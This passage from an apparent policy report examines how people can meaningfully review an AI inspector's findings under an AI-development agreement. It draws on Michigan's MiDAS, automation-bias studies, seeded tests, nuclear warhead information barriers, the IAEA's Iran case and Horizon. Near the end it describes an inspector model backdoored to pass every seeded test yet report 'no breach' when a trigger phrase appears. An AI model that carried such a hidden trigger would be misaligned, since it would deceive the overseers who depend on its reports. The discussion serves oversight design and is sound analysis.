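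Staff also relied on poor evidence. By May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reviewed 14,454 cases with some staff involvement and reversed 47.5% of them. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of these reversals to quarterly wages that the agency had averaged. One claimant's notice credited her with $733.45 in every week from early April to late June 2014. Someone reading such a file carefully would not have learned what she earned in any given week.

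A consulting firm had suggested that MiDAS only recommend decisions, leaving an examiner to review each recommendation and decide. But an examiner who disagreed with the system would have needed a manager's approval. The firm also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. Under this proposal, examiners would have found it much easier to agree with the system than to disagree.

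Even identifying who had decided a case was hard. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud determinations against one woman, but the system's log recorded the final steps as automatic processing, completed within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat. MiDAS often correctly identified conflicting records but wrongly treated the conflict as evidence of fraud. An AI inspector could similarly report correctly that a chief scientist never opened the safety results but wrongly conclude that she had not decided.

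Appeals corrected few of these errors. They resolved 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total, while the state eventually reversed about 70% of the findings that nobody had appealed. Many people did not learn of the accusation until the deadline to appeal had passed. A company with a legal department would be much less likely to overlook a finding of breach, so appeals should work better under an AI agreement.

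Michigan stopped automated fraud decisions in August 2015 and later began refunding more than $20.8 million. In January 2024 a state court approved a separate $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024). The agency's supervisors won their case because a federal appeals court found that the remaining plaintiffs had not shown a violation of clearly established law (Justia, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, 2023).

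The Michigan Legislature also changed the law. *Enrolled House Bill No. 4982* (2016) forbids fraud findings "based solely on a computer-identified discrepancy" and requires an employee to "examine the facts and independently determine" that the violation was intentional. To establish fraud from unreported earnings, the agency must now have weekly wage information from the employer. An AI agreement could include both requirements, since a duty to judge independently is of little use without evidence. It would also need a way to tell whether reviewers were judging independently.

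### Why a low override rate proves nothing

An inspectorate might cite its override rate, the share of findings that reviewers reverse, as evidence that they judge independently. As with the board that confirmed 198 of 200 findings, though, a low rate fits both careful and idle reviewers. A little algebra shows why. Let q be the share of the inspector's findings that are wrong, s the share of wrong findings that reviewers reject, and f the share of right findings that they reject by mistake. The override rate r is then

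r = q × s + (1 − q) × f

The override rate alone doesn't show how often the AI inspector is wrong or how many of its mistakes reviewers catch. If reviewers reverse 1% of findings and never reject a correct one, the inspector could be wrong 1% of the time, with reviewers catching every mistake, or wrong half the time, with reviewers catching one mistake in 50.

A high rate can be just as misleading. In the example with 10,095 flags, a reviewer who rejected every flag without reading it would be right 99% of the time and release all 95 companies or officials whose breaches the filter had caught.

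A seeded test can distinguish these cases. Planted wrong findings measure s and planted right ones measure f. With both, the inspectorate can also estimate how often the inspector is wrong:

q = (r − f) / (s − f)

Suppose reviewers reverse 10% of all real findings, 50 of 100 planted wrong findings and 2 of 100 planted right ones. The AI inspector is then wrong in about 17% of its real findings, which is (10% − 2%) / (50% − 2%). Reviewers miss half of those errors, so about one finding in twelve is a false accusation that they confirm. This calculation fails if reviewers reverse right and wrong findings at the same rate, because their decisions then don't help to tell the two apart.

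Twenty planted wrong findings are enough to tell a careful reviewer from an idle one. A reviewer who catches 90% of wrong findings will reject at least 15 of the 20 about 99% of the time, while one who catches 5% will almost never reject more than four. Distinguishing a reviewer who catches 90% from one who catches 95% would take hundreds of planted findings.

Like planted breaches, planted errors have to resemble real ones. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82% of altered digits but missed most errors that involved the rules, so a test that contained only altered digits would have made them look like good reviewers. For a realistic test, experts could take approvals that both parties accept as sound and have an AI model write a persuasive finding of breach for each, with accurate quotations but a wrong conclusion. The test should also include false findings of no breach. Whoever keeps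 the list of planted findings must remove them before they reach a governing board.

Beck and colleagues suggest spreading manipulated items throughout a task and adapting the task to how well people detect them. For example, an inspectorate could give a reviewer who misses several errors fewer findings per day, which would leave more time for each. If the extra time didn't help, the problem would probably be the reviewer's training or the wording of the rule.

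### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

One way to reduce automation bias is to have people reach their own conclusion before they see the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) summarises earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. In the West Point experiment, everyone answered before receiving advice, which may partly explain why cadets followed so little wrong advice. But Kahn and colleagues had no group that saw the advice first, so they did not test whether answering first made a difference.

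An AI inspectorate could give the reviewer the approval file and related records without the finding, ask whether the named person had made the decision, and only then show her the finding. She would still know that the machine had probably flagged any file she was given. Mixing in an equal number of unflagged files would help hide this but would double the work to about 5,000 hours a year.

This method works only if a person can form a view from the records alone. If the evidence is spread over several records, a reviewer might not see the connection until the inspector points it out. She might then be reluctant to abandon her first answer, as many participants at West Point seem to have been. She should therefore have to give reasons whether she keeps her first answer or changes it, so that neither choice is easier.

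The AI could also give no answer when it is uncertain, which is called selective prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study involving clinicians, found that this reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives. In an inspection, a false negative would be a breach that a reviewer passed as compliant. Seeded tests should therefore include cases in which the AI gives no answer.

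### Explanations that are quick to check

Explaining a finding does not necessarily help people judge it. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), online participants read explanations of what a group of drones was doing. They understood 62.5% of the mission's status correctly when the drones had acted correctly, but only 23% when the drones had acted wrongly. Five domain experts also accepted a wrong action and believed that a person was in the scene. The researchers concluded that the explanations made automation bias worse.

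Research summarised by Liu and Gao suggests that explanations reduce over-reliance on AI when checking its answer is easy compared with working out the answer alone. A finding could therefore link each factual claim to a record. A reviewer could then check in a few minutes whether, for example, the recommendation arrived at 14:00, the approval went out at 14:02 and the scientist never opened the results.

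She can't check the conclusion in the same way. The scientist might have discussed the results in a meeting the day before, and links to accurate records would not reveal that the inspector had left out the calendar entry. Beck and colleagues found a similar limit. People did fairly well when they could compare a figure with a table, but badly when they had to apply the rules.

The finding could help a reviewer more if it also listed the strongest evidence against its conclusion and where the inspector had looked for such evidence. She could then spend her time where the inspector had not looked. Separating the facts from the interpretation would also show her what she still has to judge for herself.

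### A second AI as critic

A second AI system could look for errors in a finding before a person sees it. Liu and Gao tested how well AI models check another tool's claims. They gave eleven model configurations pairs of software functions, along with notes from an automated analysis. In each pair, one function had a security flaw and the other had the flaw repaired. Some notes falsely stated that a missing safety check was present, and others falsely stated that an existing check was missing.

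False assurances reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it. If critics of AI inspectors behaved the same way, they would be better at correcting false accusations than at questioning findings of no breach. Brown and colleagues found the opposite on most of their tasks, so the parties should test a critic on both kinds of error.

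Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. The instruction that worked best at first failed when Liu and Gao repeated the test on new data. It was more effective to check each note against the code in a separate step, then show the model which notes had failed. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points on 300 new pairs. A second model gained about half as much, but that gain was not statistically significant.

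An inspectorate could use the same method by having the critic check each factual claim in a finding separately against the records and showing the reviewer which claims failed. This would work for times, names and quotations, but the critic can't establish whether someone made a decision any more directly than the inspector can. Reviewers could also become less careful when the critic and the inspector agree.

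The critic's largest benefit may be that it leaves people fewer cases to review. Suppose it removes 90% of the 10,000 false findings and keeps all 95 real ones. Reviewers would then receive 1,095 findings and, with the same 2,500 hours, could spend more than two hours on each. They could read the whole file, question the people involved and consider an explanation that neither machine had generated.

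No person would see the 9,000 findings the critic removed. If it also removed 10% of the real ones, the inspectorate would miss nine or ten breaches on top of the five the filter had missed. The inspectorate would have to plant real breaches among the critic's cases to find out how many it removes.

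## Reviewing a finding when the evidence must stay secret

To check a finding of breach, a reviewer has to read the approval file and related messages. Company A agreed to the inspection on the understanding that nobody from its rival, Company B, would ever read them. An AI inspector suits both companies because it can read everything A has, report almost nothing and then have its memory erased. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that AI-enabled verification may be especially effective because it could allow "zero-knowledge review of sensitive information", in which B would learn only whether A kept the rule. But a reviewer who sees only that result can't tell whether it is right.

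Weapons inspectors also face this conflict. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) observes that a barrier that hides a state's secrets from inspectors also hides anything that could confirm the state's declaration. Some information has to get through for inspectors to have any confidence.

### One bit, a short report or a redacted extract

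Suppose the AI inspector reports only "breach" or "no breach" for each approval. Of the 1,000 approvals it examines, 100 are breaches. It correctly reports 95 of these, but also reports 45 of the 900 sound approvals as breaches. A reviewer who knows these rates can calculate that a breach report has a 68% chance of being correct (95 out of 140). But that probability is the same for all 140 reports, so she cannot tell which of them belong to the roughly one third that are false.

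A short report with reasons gives the human verifier more information than the finding alone. If it includes the facts, such as an approval given in two minutes and safety results that nobody opened, she can judge for herself whether they amount to a breach. But she has to rely on the machine for those facts, and if it misread a log, her conclusion can be wrong even when her reasoning is sound.

Reports in free prose can also leak secrets. A sentence about why the safety results were worrying might reveal what A's new model can do. The parties could replace the prose with a form. Ten yes-or-no boxes allow only 1,024 different reports, which limits what the form can leak, however much the inspector has read. But the form would cover only the circumstances its drafters thought of, and may well leave out the fact that clears a scientist.

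A redacted extract would let the reviewer see some of the original evidence. Glaser, Barak and colleagues devised a way to do this for a warhead's radiation signature in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2020). They reduce the signature to 12 numbers and punch them into a card, along with arbitrary extra data. A machine reads the card and displays its hash, a fingerprint that changes if the owner alters any of the data. Nobody can recover the numbers from the hash, and the extra data stops an inspector from guessing them by trying plausible ones until the hash matches. The owner can later lay a mask over the card that exposes only the holes both sides have agreed on. One mask proves that certain counts are below 8,192 without revealing what they are.

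A could similarly publish a fingerprint of each passage in its files when someone writes it, and later show the reviewer some passages with the rest covered. She would know that A had not rewritten them for the inspection, although they could have been misleading from the start. Memos are harder to redact than punched cards, which have the same numbers in the same places, because someone has to choose which sentences to cover in each memo. If A chooses, it could cover damaging lines and call them secret, and if the AI inspector chooses, the reviewer depends on its judgment again. The best evidence that a scientist weighed the risks may be a technical argument that A has to keep secret.

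### Pass and fail lights in warhead inspection

A treaty on dismantling nuclear warheads would require inspectors to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning how its owner designed it. One proposed solution is an information barrier, a device that takes detailed measurements but shows the inspector only a pass or fail light. It may compare the object with a template (the signature of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine) or check a property, such as whether the amount of plutonium exceeds a threshold.

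The device that Glaser and colleagues built compares the 12 measured counts, N, with the 12 template counts, T, by calculating

χ² = Σ (Nᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

The larger the result, the less the object resembles the template. With a threshold of 30, a genuine item would fail about once in 1,000 measurements, and a plutonium ball passed all 100 of the team's measurements. The two sides would negotiate the threshold, and anyone can follow the formula. But the inspector can't see whether the device applied the formula to the object in the room.

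Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that such barriers therefore shift the problem from the warhead to the device. Both sides have to check the device, for different reasons. In *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, Tolk (2007) calls the host's check certification and the inspector's check authentication. Certification establishes that the device reveals no secrets. Authentication establishes that it works as specified and that nobody has altered it to give false results.

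Each side wants to be the last to handle the device. Under New START, the US–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it, or copies of it, 30 days ahead. The host could partly dismantle the equipment during an eight-hour examination with the inspector present, and stored it between uses. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) warns that certification gives the host an excellent chance to tamper. Testing the device beforehand is not enough. Tolk notes that a hidden switch could make it work correctly in tests and give false results in use. The inspectors also can't take the device away to examine it once it has measured a secret object.

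MacArthur and colleagues propose that the host certify several identical copies, and that the inspectors then pick one to use and at least one to take home. Suppose the inspectors use one of ten copies and dismantle five others. If dismantling always exposes tampering, the host's best option is to alter a single copy and hope that the inspectors use it, which would happen one time in ten.

Even so, nobody had successfully authenticated an information barrier as of 2020, according to Glaser and colleagues. The United States had once certified one for use on a classified object in front of Russian visitors, but the visitors had no way to authenticate it, so they could watch its light but had to take the Americans' word for what it meant.

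Modern chips are a major obstacle because they contain millions of components too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. Kowitt and colleagues instead built a barrier from about 500 ordinary electronic parts, each big enough to X-ray or take apart. Only 15 of the parts carry the raw signal. The device counts neutrons in time windows the parties agreed on and displays the total as a row of lights. In tests, it distinguished highly enriched uranium, which stood in for a real warhead, from depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake. Kowitt and colleagues caution that someone could still swap a part during manufacture or shipping, and that they have not addressed how to authenticate the detector, cables or neutron source.

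An AI inspector would be much harder to authenticate. It needs the kind of chips that Kowitt and colleagues avoided, and it applies a model with billions of parameters instead of a formula with 12 terms. MacArthur and colleagues advise each side not to accept "black boxes" from the other, meaning elements that the receiving side doesn't fully understand, and neither side fully understands a language model.

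Some physicists have tried to avoid recording the secret. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a method that relies much less on information barriers. The host preloads each detector with the difference between a fixed total and the count that a genuine warhead would add. A genuine warhead brings every detector to the same total, so the inspector sees a uniform image that reveals nothing about the design. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports an experiment that confirmed key aspects of the idea. It's hard to see how this could work for approvals, because the method requires a matching template and no two real decisions leave the same records.

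### A Chinese neural network for judging warheads

Researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy have proposed replacing the template with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights set in training. In *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* (Lyu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), the network takes scrambled measurements of a secret object and outputs 1 for a real warhead or 0 for a fake. The scheme is a close precedent for an AI inspector that reports one bit.

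Lyu and colleagues object to templates because inspectors can't be sure the template warhead is real, the template may leak secrets, and it works only for warheads of the same design. In their scheme, the host state first declares its nuclear material. The two sides then jointly simulate measurements of many real and fake warheads, train the network on the results and seal it. For the inspection, the host builds a plastic wall with 400 holes and fills 60% of them with rods, in a pattern it keeps secret. A neutron source causes fission in the object, and the resulting neutrons pass through the wall to 1,024 detectors. The wall scrambles the image, and the network turns the 1,024 counts into a single answer.

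So far the scheme exists only in simulation. The simulated real warhead contained 12 kg of uranium enriched to about 96%. One fake had uranium enriched to only 49%, and another was missing 4 kg of the uranium. Lyu and colleagues report that the network can tell real warheads from fakes, but they don't give an error rate.

They also simulated loose pieces of uranium with the same mass and enrichment as a warhead, and trained the network to count these as real. They regard the network's identical treatment of a warhead and a heap of pieces as evidence that it doesn't reveal the warhead's shape. But it also means that an answer of 1 confirms only that the object contains enough suitable uranium for a chain reaction. A state might be able to hand over loose uranium and keep the warhead. An inspector who saw only the answer would have to know how the two sides had labelled the training examples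 to interpret it. Interpreting an AI inspector's finding of "breach" would likewise require knowing how its training examples had been labelled.

Joint training answers one objection to AI inspectors, because neither side has to accept a model the other built alone. But it doesn't give the network the certainty of a zero-knowledge proof, the cryptographic method on which Lyu and colleagues base their scheme. They explain the method with a ring-shaped tunnel blocked by a locked door. Someone who claims to know the password walks in on either side, and a checker then calls out which side to come back from. A person who doesn't know the password will have entered on the right side half the time, and so has a 1 in 65,536 chance of succeeding 16 times in a row.

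That calculation works because an impostor has a one-in-two chance of passing each round, whatever trick the impostor tries. Nobody has established a similar limit for the network. A fake that passes with one arrangement of rods might pass with every arrangement, so repeating the measurement might add little. Physicists could at least count the network's mistakes on objects built with known amounts of uranium, whereas A and B disagree about the right answer for some approvals.

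### Proof of execution and proof of judgment

The AI inspector's sealed processor can prove which program ran. Cryptographers can also produce a zero-knowledge proof that a particular neural network gave a particular answer, without revealing the data it used. Harack and colleagues consider such proofs impractical at scale because they require so much computation, and they doubt that the method suits every question about AI governance. But even a perfect proof that required little computation would establish only the first two claims in this table.

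| Claim | What could support it |
|---|---|
| The agreed program ran without changes | Attestation by the processor, or a zero-knowledge proof |
| It read the records that A had committed to | Matching fingerprints, as on the punched card |
| A had committed to all the relevant records | Independent evidence, such as interviews or network logs |
| The program is usually right | Seeded tests |
| The program is right about this approval | Someone's examination of the evidence |

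Suppose the chief scientist writes to a colleague, "I'd sign anything on a Friday", and the model takes the joke as an admission. The proof would show that the agreed model read the genuine message and reported a breach, but not that the model interpreted the message correctly. If the inspector's operator then told the board that the finding was "cryptographically verified", members could easily think that someone had confirmed the breach.

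Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification*, an article for the legal and security publication Lawfare, that code has an advantage over human inspectors because programmers can write it to remember and transmit no more than the job requires. All parties can also inspect the code "down to the byte" and prove it correct for its purpose, which is impossible with a person. Harack cites a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic showed how organisations could inspect code together and run it on data they kept from each other.

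This argument is strong on certification, because A's engineers can read the code that reduces the model's answer to one bit and confirm that nothing else gets out. The remaining danger is the hardware, which Harack would not trust against a determined great power. The argument also holds for checks that ordinary code performs, such as whether an approval predates a run.

It is much weaker for judgments that a neural network makes. B can confirm that the model is the agreed one by checking that all of its billions of weights match the agreed copy. But nobody can yet tell from those weights whether the model will treat a two-minute approval as a real decision. Proving the model "correct for the purpose" would also require a precise definition of a correct answer, which A and B don't have.

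The 2025 report by Harack and colleagues describes how a developer might train a model to hide its abilities unless someone enters a password. Ordinary tests would find nothing unusual, and a search of the weights might fail too, because researchers don't understand well enough how models work. Someone could corrupt an AI inspector in the same way, so that it passed every seeded test but reported "no breach" whenever a file contained a certain phrase. This would be Tolk's hidden switch, and choosing among copies at random would not help, because every copy would contain it. The parties could choose a model that someone else had trained before anyone proposed the agreement, but they would then be relying on the model's history rather than on an inspection of it.

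Harack is right that people offer no such guarantee either, because human judgment is no easier to inspect. A human reviewer's advantage is that she can look at the evidence independently of the machine, but only if the parties let her.

### Isolated auditors

Harack and colleagues describe how a few people might see secret evidence without taking it home. A and B would set up a data centre in a neutral location and jointly monitor its hardware, staff and security. Human assessors would work inside, and A would have to approve each part of the data they saw. After each judgment, an assessor could send out one bit of information. Harack and colleagues don't specify how the bit would be sent, but they mention flags that observers could watch from far outside the building.

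Baker and colleagues also mention physically isolating volunteer auditors. Harack and colleagues would reserve isolation that lasts years for disputes that could otherwise bring down the agreement. They suggest showing these auditors the most sensitive material early in their term and less sensitive material later, so that the auditors could do useful work while the secrets they had learned went out of date.

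This arrangement restores much of the human judgment, because a person reads the original records and decides what they mean. But the governing board still receives only one bit and can't review it. The board fails the information test just as it would with a machine, and the authority has moved to the auditors. Many people would find that easier to accept, since the auditors are human verifiers who have read the file. Isolating the auditors postpones the risk their memories pose to A but doesn't remove it.

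A's power to refuse access creates another difficulty. A company with something to hide could refuse to show the assessors the relevant messages, and so could an honest company whose messages contained its best research ideas. The agreement would have to specify beforehand how to interpret a refusal.

### A limited number of questions

Reviewers could instead stay outside and put questions to whoever has access to the records, with a limit on how much information they receive. The answers to twenty yes-or-no questions would reveal at most 20 bits, which is far too little to describe a training method. But a good questioner could still learn a lot about one approval, because each question can depend on the previous answer. For example, a reviewer could ask whether the scientist attended a meeting about the run, then whether it was before the approval, and then whether anyone there argued against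 going ahead.

This lets people direct the inquiry and pursue explanations that the drafters never considered. But if the AI inspector answers the questions, any mistakes in its finding may recur in its answers. A model from a different developer might make different mistakes, and an isolated human auditor could check the records directly. With a human auditor inside and the reviewers outside, the board would get some reasons as well as a verdict, while disclosing perhaps 20 bits of information per case.

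A low limit doesn't make every question safe, because a single bit can be valuable if the question is well chosen. Harack and colleagues give the example of a test that reveals whether a state's AI model can recognise a particular camouflage pattern, which would expose a military weakness. B might also ask whether A's scientists had discussed a certain training technique, and claim that the answer was relevant to the approval. A therefore needs to see the questions and have a chance to object. But if it sees them all in advance, it can prepare its records to suit them. Harack and colleagues call this the problem of who watches the watchers, and suggest giving people from neutral states somewhat more access than either side would give the other.

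### A panel that opens a few cases

A third option is for a small panel with security clearance to open a few complete files. In those cases, the panel could meet all the conditions for a meaningful review. Its members could read the originals, question the scientist and write down why they agreed or disagreed with the machine's finding.

The panel could also use a random sample to learn about the cases it leaves closed. Suppose the AI inspector makes 100 findings in a year and the panel opens 20, drawn at random after the inspector has submitted them all. If all 20 are right, the panel can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 12 of the 100 are wrong. That many mistakes would still be possible, so sampling can't replace opening the file of a company that disputes a finding. An innocent company would often have good reason to agree to have its file opened.

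The panel reveals more than the other two arrangements, since several people would leave knowing what was in 20 of the companies' most sensitive files. To reduce the damage, A could publish fingerprints of its files now and let the panel open the files in two years, when many of the secrets would have lost their value. Harack and colleagues propose this kind of delayed disclosure, known as cryptographic escrow, to make the early stages of an agreement less threatening, but they also point out that a lie may go undetected until much later. A model that a company trained in breach of the agreement could be several generations old by the time anyone read the file.

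## From finding to verdict: governing boards, diplomats and courts

A finding that survives review still binds nobody until a board, government or court issues a verdict based on it. They must decide how much doubt to accept, whether the breach is serious enough to count, and what response would be wise. Better evidence helps with these decisions but can't settle them.

Numbers can at least make the question of doubt clearer. In the example of an inspector that reports only one bit, a report of breach had a 68% chance of being correct. Whether that is enough to condemn company A depends on how a board member weighs the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability of a real breach, F the harm of condemning an innocent company, and M the harm of clearing a guilty one. Condemning A does less expected harm than clearing it when

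p > F / (F + M)

A member who considers the two mistakes equally harmful needs a probability above 50% and would condemn A. A member who considers a false accusation four times as harmful needs more than 80% and would clear A. They agree about the evidence and the inspector's error rates but disagree about F and M, which depend partly on whether a false accusation would drive A's government out of the agreement.

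### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two governments discussed sending inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), each number was a political judgment about how much remaining uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from a technical expert. Both sides also knew that inspectors could spy.

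Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 tremors a year were ambiguous and five were secret tests. If inspectors chose sites at random, three inspections would have a 14% chance of reaching at least one test, and seven would have a 31% chance. Seismologists could calculate both figures, and better instruments would raise them by reducing the number of ambiguous tremors. But seismologists could not use their science to determine whether a 31% risk of exposure would deter Moscow, or whether the extra assurance was worth four more foreign visits to Soviet territory.

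The talks on a complete ban failed. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection.

A more accurate AI inspector would similarly reduce the doubt but would not determine how much is tolerable. Daley argues that it could even make agreement harder. Better analysis detects more breaches but also reveals more about a rival's secrets, and domestic opponents of an agreement can use any remaining doubt to demand more access. For an agreement on large training runs, Daley suggests that the parties decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and what consequences follow. People would then make these judgments before knowing whom a verdict would hurt, but only for the kinds of breach they had foreseen.

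### Who finds non-compliance at the IAEA

The IAEA separates the finding from the verdict. Its secretariat (the inspectors, analysts and other staff under Director General Rafael Grossi) gathers evidence and reports on it. The Board of Governors, which has 35 member states, decides whether a state is in non-compliance. The agency's Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

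Iran's safeguards agreement also allows the Board to find that the agency "is not able to verify" that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. The Board can make this finding without proof that the state diverted anything. An AI agreement would need a similar provision, or a company could avoid an adverse verdict by making its records impossible to inspect.

The line between the two bodies is less clear than the Statute implies. At a press conference in Geneva in June 2026, Grossi told a journalist that "we don't even condemn Iran", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Press Conference*. But he added that when states fail to comply with norms, the agency says so and supports this with its technical opinion. If the secretariat reports that a state failed to declare material it had a duty to declare, it has already applied the law to the facts, as an AI inspector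 would if it reported a "breach".

Many arms control treaties have no such board. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, written with James McKeon, Panda (2026) contrasts the IAEA's work with agreements in which each party judges for itself whether the other is complying. An AI agreement between the United States and China might work this way. Each government would then compare the AI inspector's finding with its own intelligence, and the finding would bind neither of them. Panda also observes that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, even when technology was a limit too.

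### Iran, from report to resolution

The Iran case of 2025 shows how much a board can add to a technical report. In November 2024 the IAEA's Board asked Grossi for a comprehensive assessment of whether Iran had undeclared nuclear material. The agency's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), dated 31 May, drew on all the safeguards-relevant information it had. The report concluded that three locations, and possibly others, had belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s, according to Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025).

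The evidence included uranium particles, produced by human activity, that had been found at several undeclared locations. Iran had given no technically credible explanation for them. The agency could not determine whether the material at three locations had been used up, had been mixed with declared material or was still outside its supervision.

The Board voted twelve days later. Its resolution, which shares the report's title, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), notes each of Grossi's conclusions and then adds the Board's own findings. The Board found that Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate fully over the undeclared material amounted to non-compliance, and separately that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted nothing. It also found that the case raised questions for the Security Council, but deferred decisions on the timing and content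 of a formal report.

Each step required a judgment that no one could make from the particles alone. Faced with doubt, the Board treated the lack of a credible explanation as a reason to find against Iran. Iran argued the opposite in a note to the agency, saying that without verifiable technical proof, conclusions can only be politically motivated. Members could also reasonably disagree about how serious the matter still was, since the programme had ended about two decades earlier. The Board based its verdict on Iran's recent refusal to explain the material. It did not find that Iran was building a bomb, and *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* stresses that a finding of non-compliance does not confirm a secret weapons programme.

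Opinions differed most on the response. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) argued that the same report justified both censure and referral to the Security Council. The Board censured Iran without immediately referring it and expressed support for the talks then under way between Washington and Tehran. UN Geneva's *Atomic watchdog says Iran not complying with nuclear safeguards* (2025) gives the vote as 19 in favour and three against, with 11 abstentions. DW reported that Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against and that two members did not vote.

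Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran suspended cooperation by law. In November the Board passed another resolution, urging Iran to provide information on its enriched uranium. Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on how inspections would resume, according to Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025). In June 2026 the Board voted 21 to three, with ten abstentions, for a text that referred back to its finding of non-compliance (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026). The Board had still not settled when to report to the Security Council.

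Even with a more accurate report, the Board would have had to predict whether its November resolution would bring Iran back to inspections or drive it further away, and decide which risk to take.

### The dispute over Mosaic

Some critics of the 2025 report claim that its conclusions came from a machine. They say the IAEA relied on Mosaic, a predictive AI system from Palantir, an American data company that also works for the US and Israeli militaries. TRANSCEND Media Service's *The Key Nuclear Allegation That Started the Iran-Israeli War* repeats a claim that Mosaic's data shaped the May report by flagging anomalies at two Iranian sites. Byline Times' *Palantir’s Double Conflict of Interest in the War Against Iran* (2026) says Mosaic flagged an apparent surge of enriched uranium between 6 and 12 June 2025. If a machine's inference did pass through the secretariat and the Board without anyone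 really judging it, it would be the clearest real case of the delegation that opponents of AI inspection fear.

Mosaic is a set of more than 20 applications, not one AI system. The IAEA (2018) described it in a news release as a three-year, €41 million modernisation of the safeguards department's computers. About 150 in-house professionals produced the applications, which include tools for planning inspections, processing states' declarations and replacing paper files.

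Bloomberg's *Peter Thiel in Eye of Iran Storm as Deadline Looms for Trump* (2018), which cites officials and agency documents, reports that a modified version of Palantir's predictive-policing software was central to Mosaic's analysis. The software turned databases into maps of the links between people, places and nuclear material. It also helped the agency plan and justify unscheduled visits, of which Iran had received 60 since 2016.

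The agency's staff describe a similar tool, the Collaborative Analysis Platform, which may be the same software. Claude, Coyne and Calle (2017) present it in *Data Fusion at Scale* as an aid to the groups of staff who evaluate each state. Iancu, Wilson and Erlendsson explain how it organises more than a billion records so that staff can compare a state's nuclear activity with its declarations. Such software can influence where inspectors go and which inconsistencies they investigate.

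The evidence that it produced the 2025 conclusions is much weaker. Byline Times cites no agency document for its claim, and a surge that began on 6 June could not have shaped a report dated 31 May. TRANSCEND's account relies on a Substack newsletter that puts the Board's resolution on 6 June, six days early. PassBlue's *Palantir, Seemingly Everywhere All at Once* (2025), an essay by the former IAEA legal officer Mona Ali Khalil, says only that Palantir "apparently" played a role.

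The resolution bases its finding of non-compliance on uranium particles, missing equipment and years of unanswered questions, none of which requires a prediction. It mentions Iran's growing stock of highly enriched uranium as a concern, but not as a ground for the finding. Inspectors had also checked most of that stock directly. According to the IAEA's November 2025 report under the same title, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the attacks began, and the agency had verified 432.9 kg of it.

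Grossi rejected the allegation at a press conference in New York on 29 October 2025. Citizen Portal's *Grossi* (2025), an AI-generated summary of the event, quotes him as replying "Nothing further from the truth" to the idea that the agency blindly follows an AI platform's conclusions. According to the summary, AI helps filter and order information, while inspectors draw the conclusions from observation and cross-checked evidence. UNifeed's *UN / IAEA Grossi Presser* (2025) also records him denying that an IAEA report had led to a war and saying that the report contained nothing fundamentally different from earlier ones.

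Grossi has an obvious interest in this answer, but it fits the documents better than the allegation does. It doesn't settle the question of filtering, because inspectors who draw every conclusion themselves may still depend on software to select what they see. Andreas Persbo, who then ran the verification organisation Vertic, warned Bloomberg in 2018 that a false assumption in such a system could produce false results and lead its users to believe them.

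An inspectorate could prevent much of this dispute by recording, for each contested finding, which leads came from software and which evidence people had confirmed without it. The board could see this list even if the evidence had to stay secret. For the uranium particles, the list would cite physical samples. If a chief scientist had never really decided a finding, the list might contain no evidence that people had confirmed independently, and the board would know to be cautious.

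### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Courts have stronger powers to test evidence than most treaty boards, yet British courts convicted people because of figures from faulty accounting software. The Post Office began installing the software, Horizon, in its branches in 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran it responsible. Courts convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015, about 700 of them in prosecutions that the Post Office itself brought.

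In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by legislation in 2024. In the cases the Court of Appeal overturned, prosecutors had relied on Horizon's figures without independent evidence that any money was missing.

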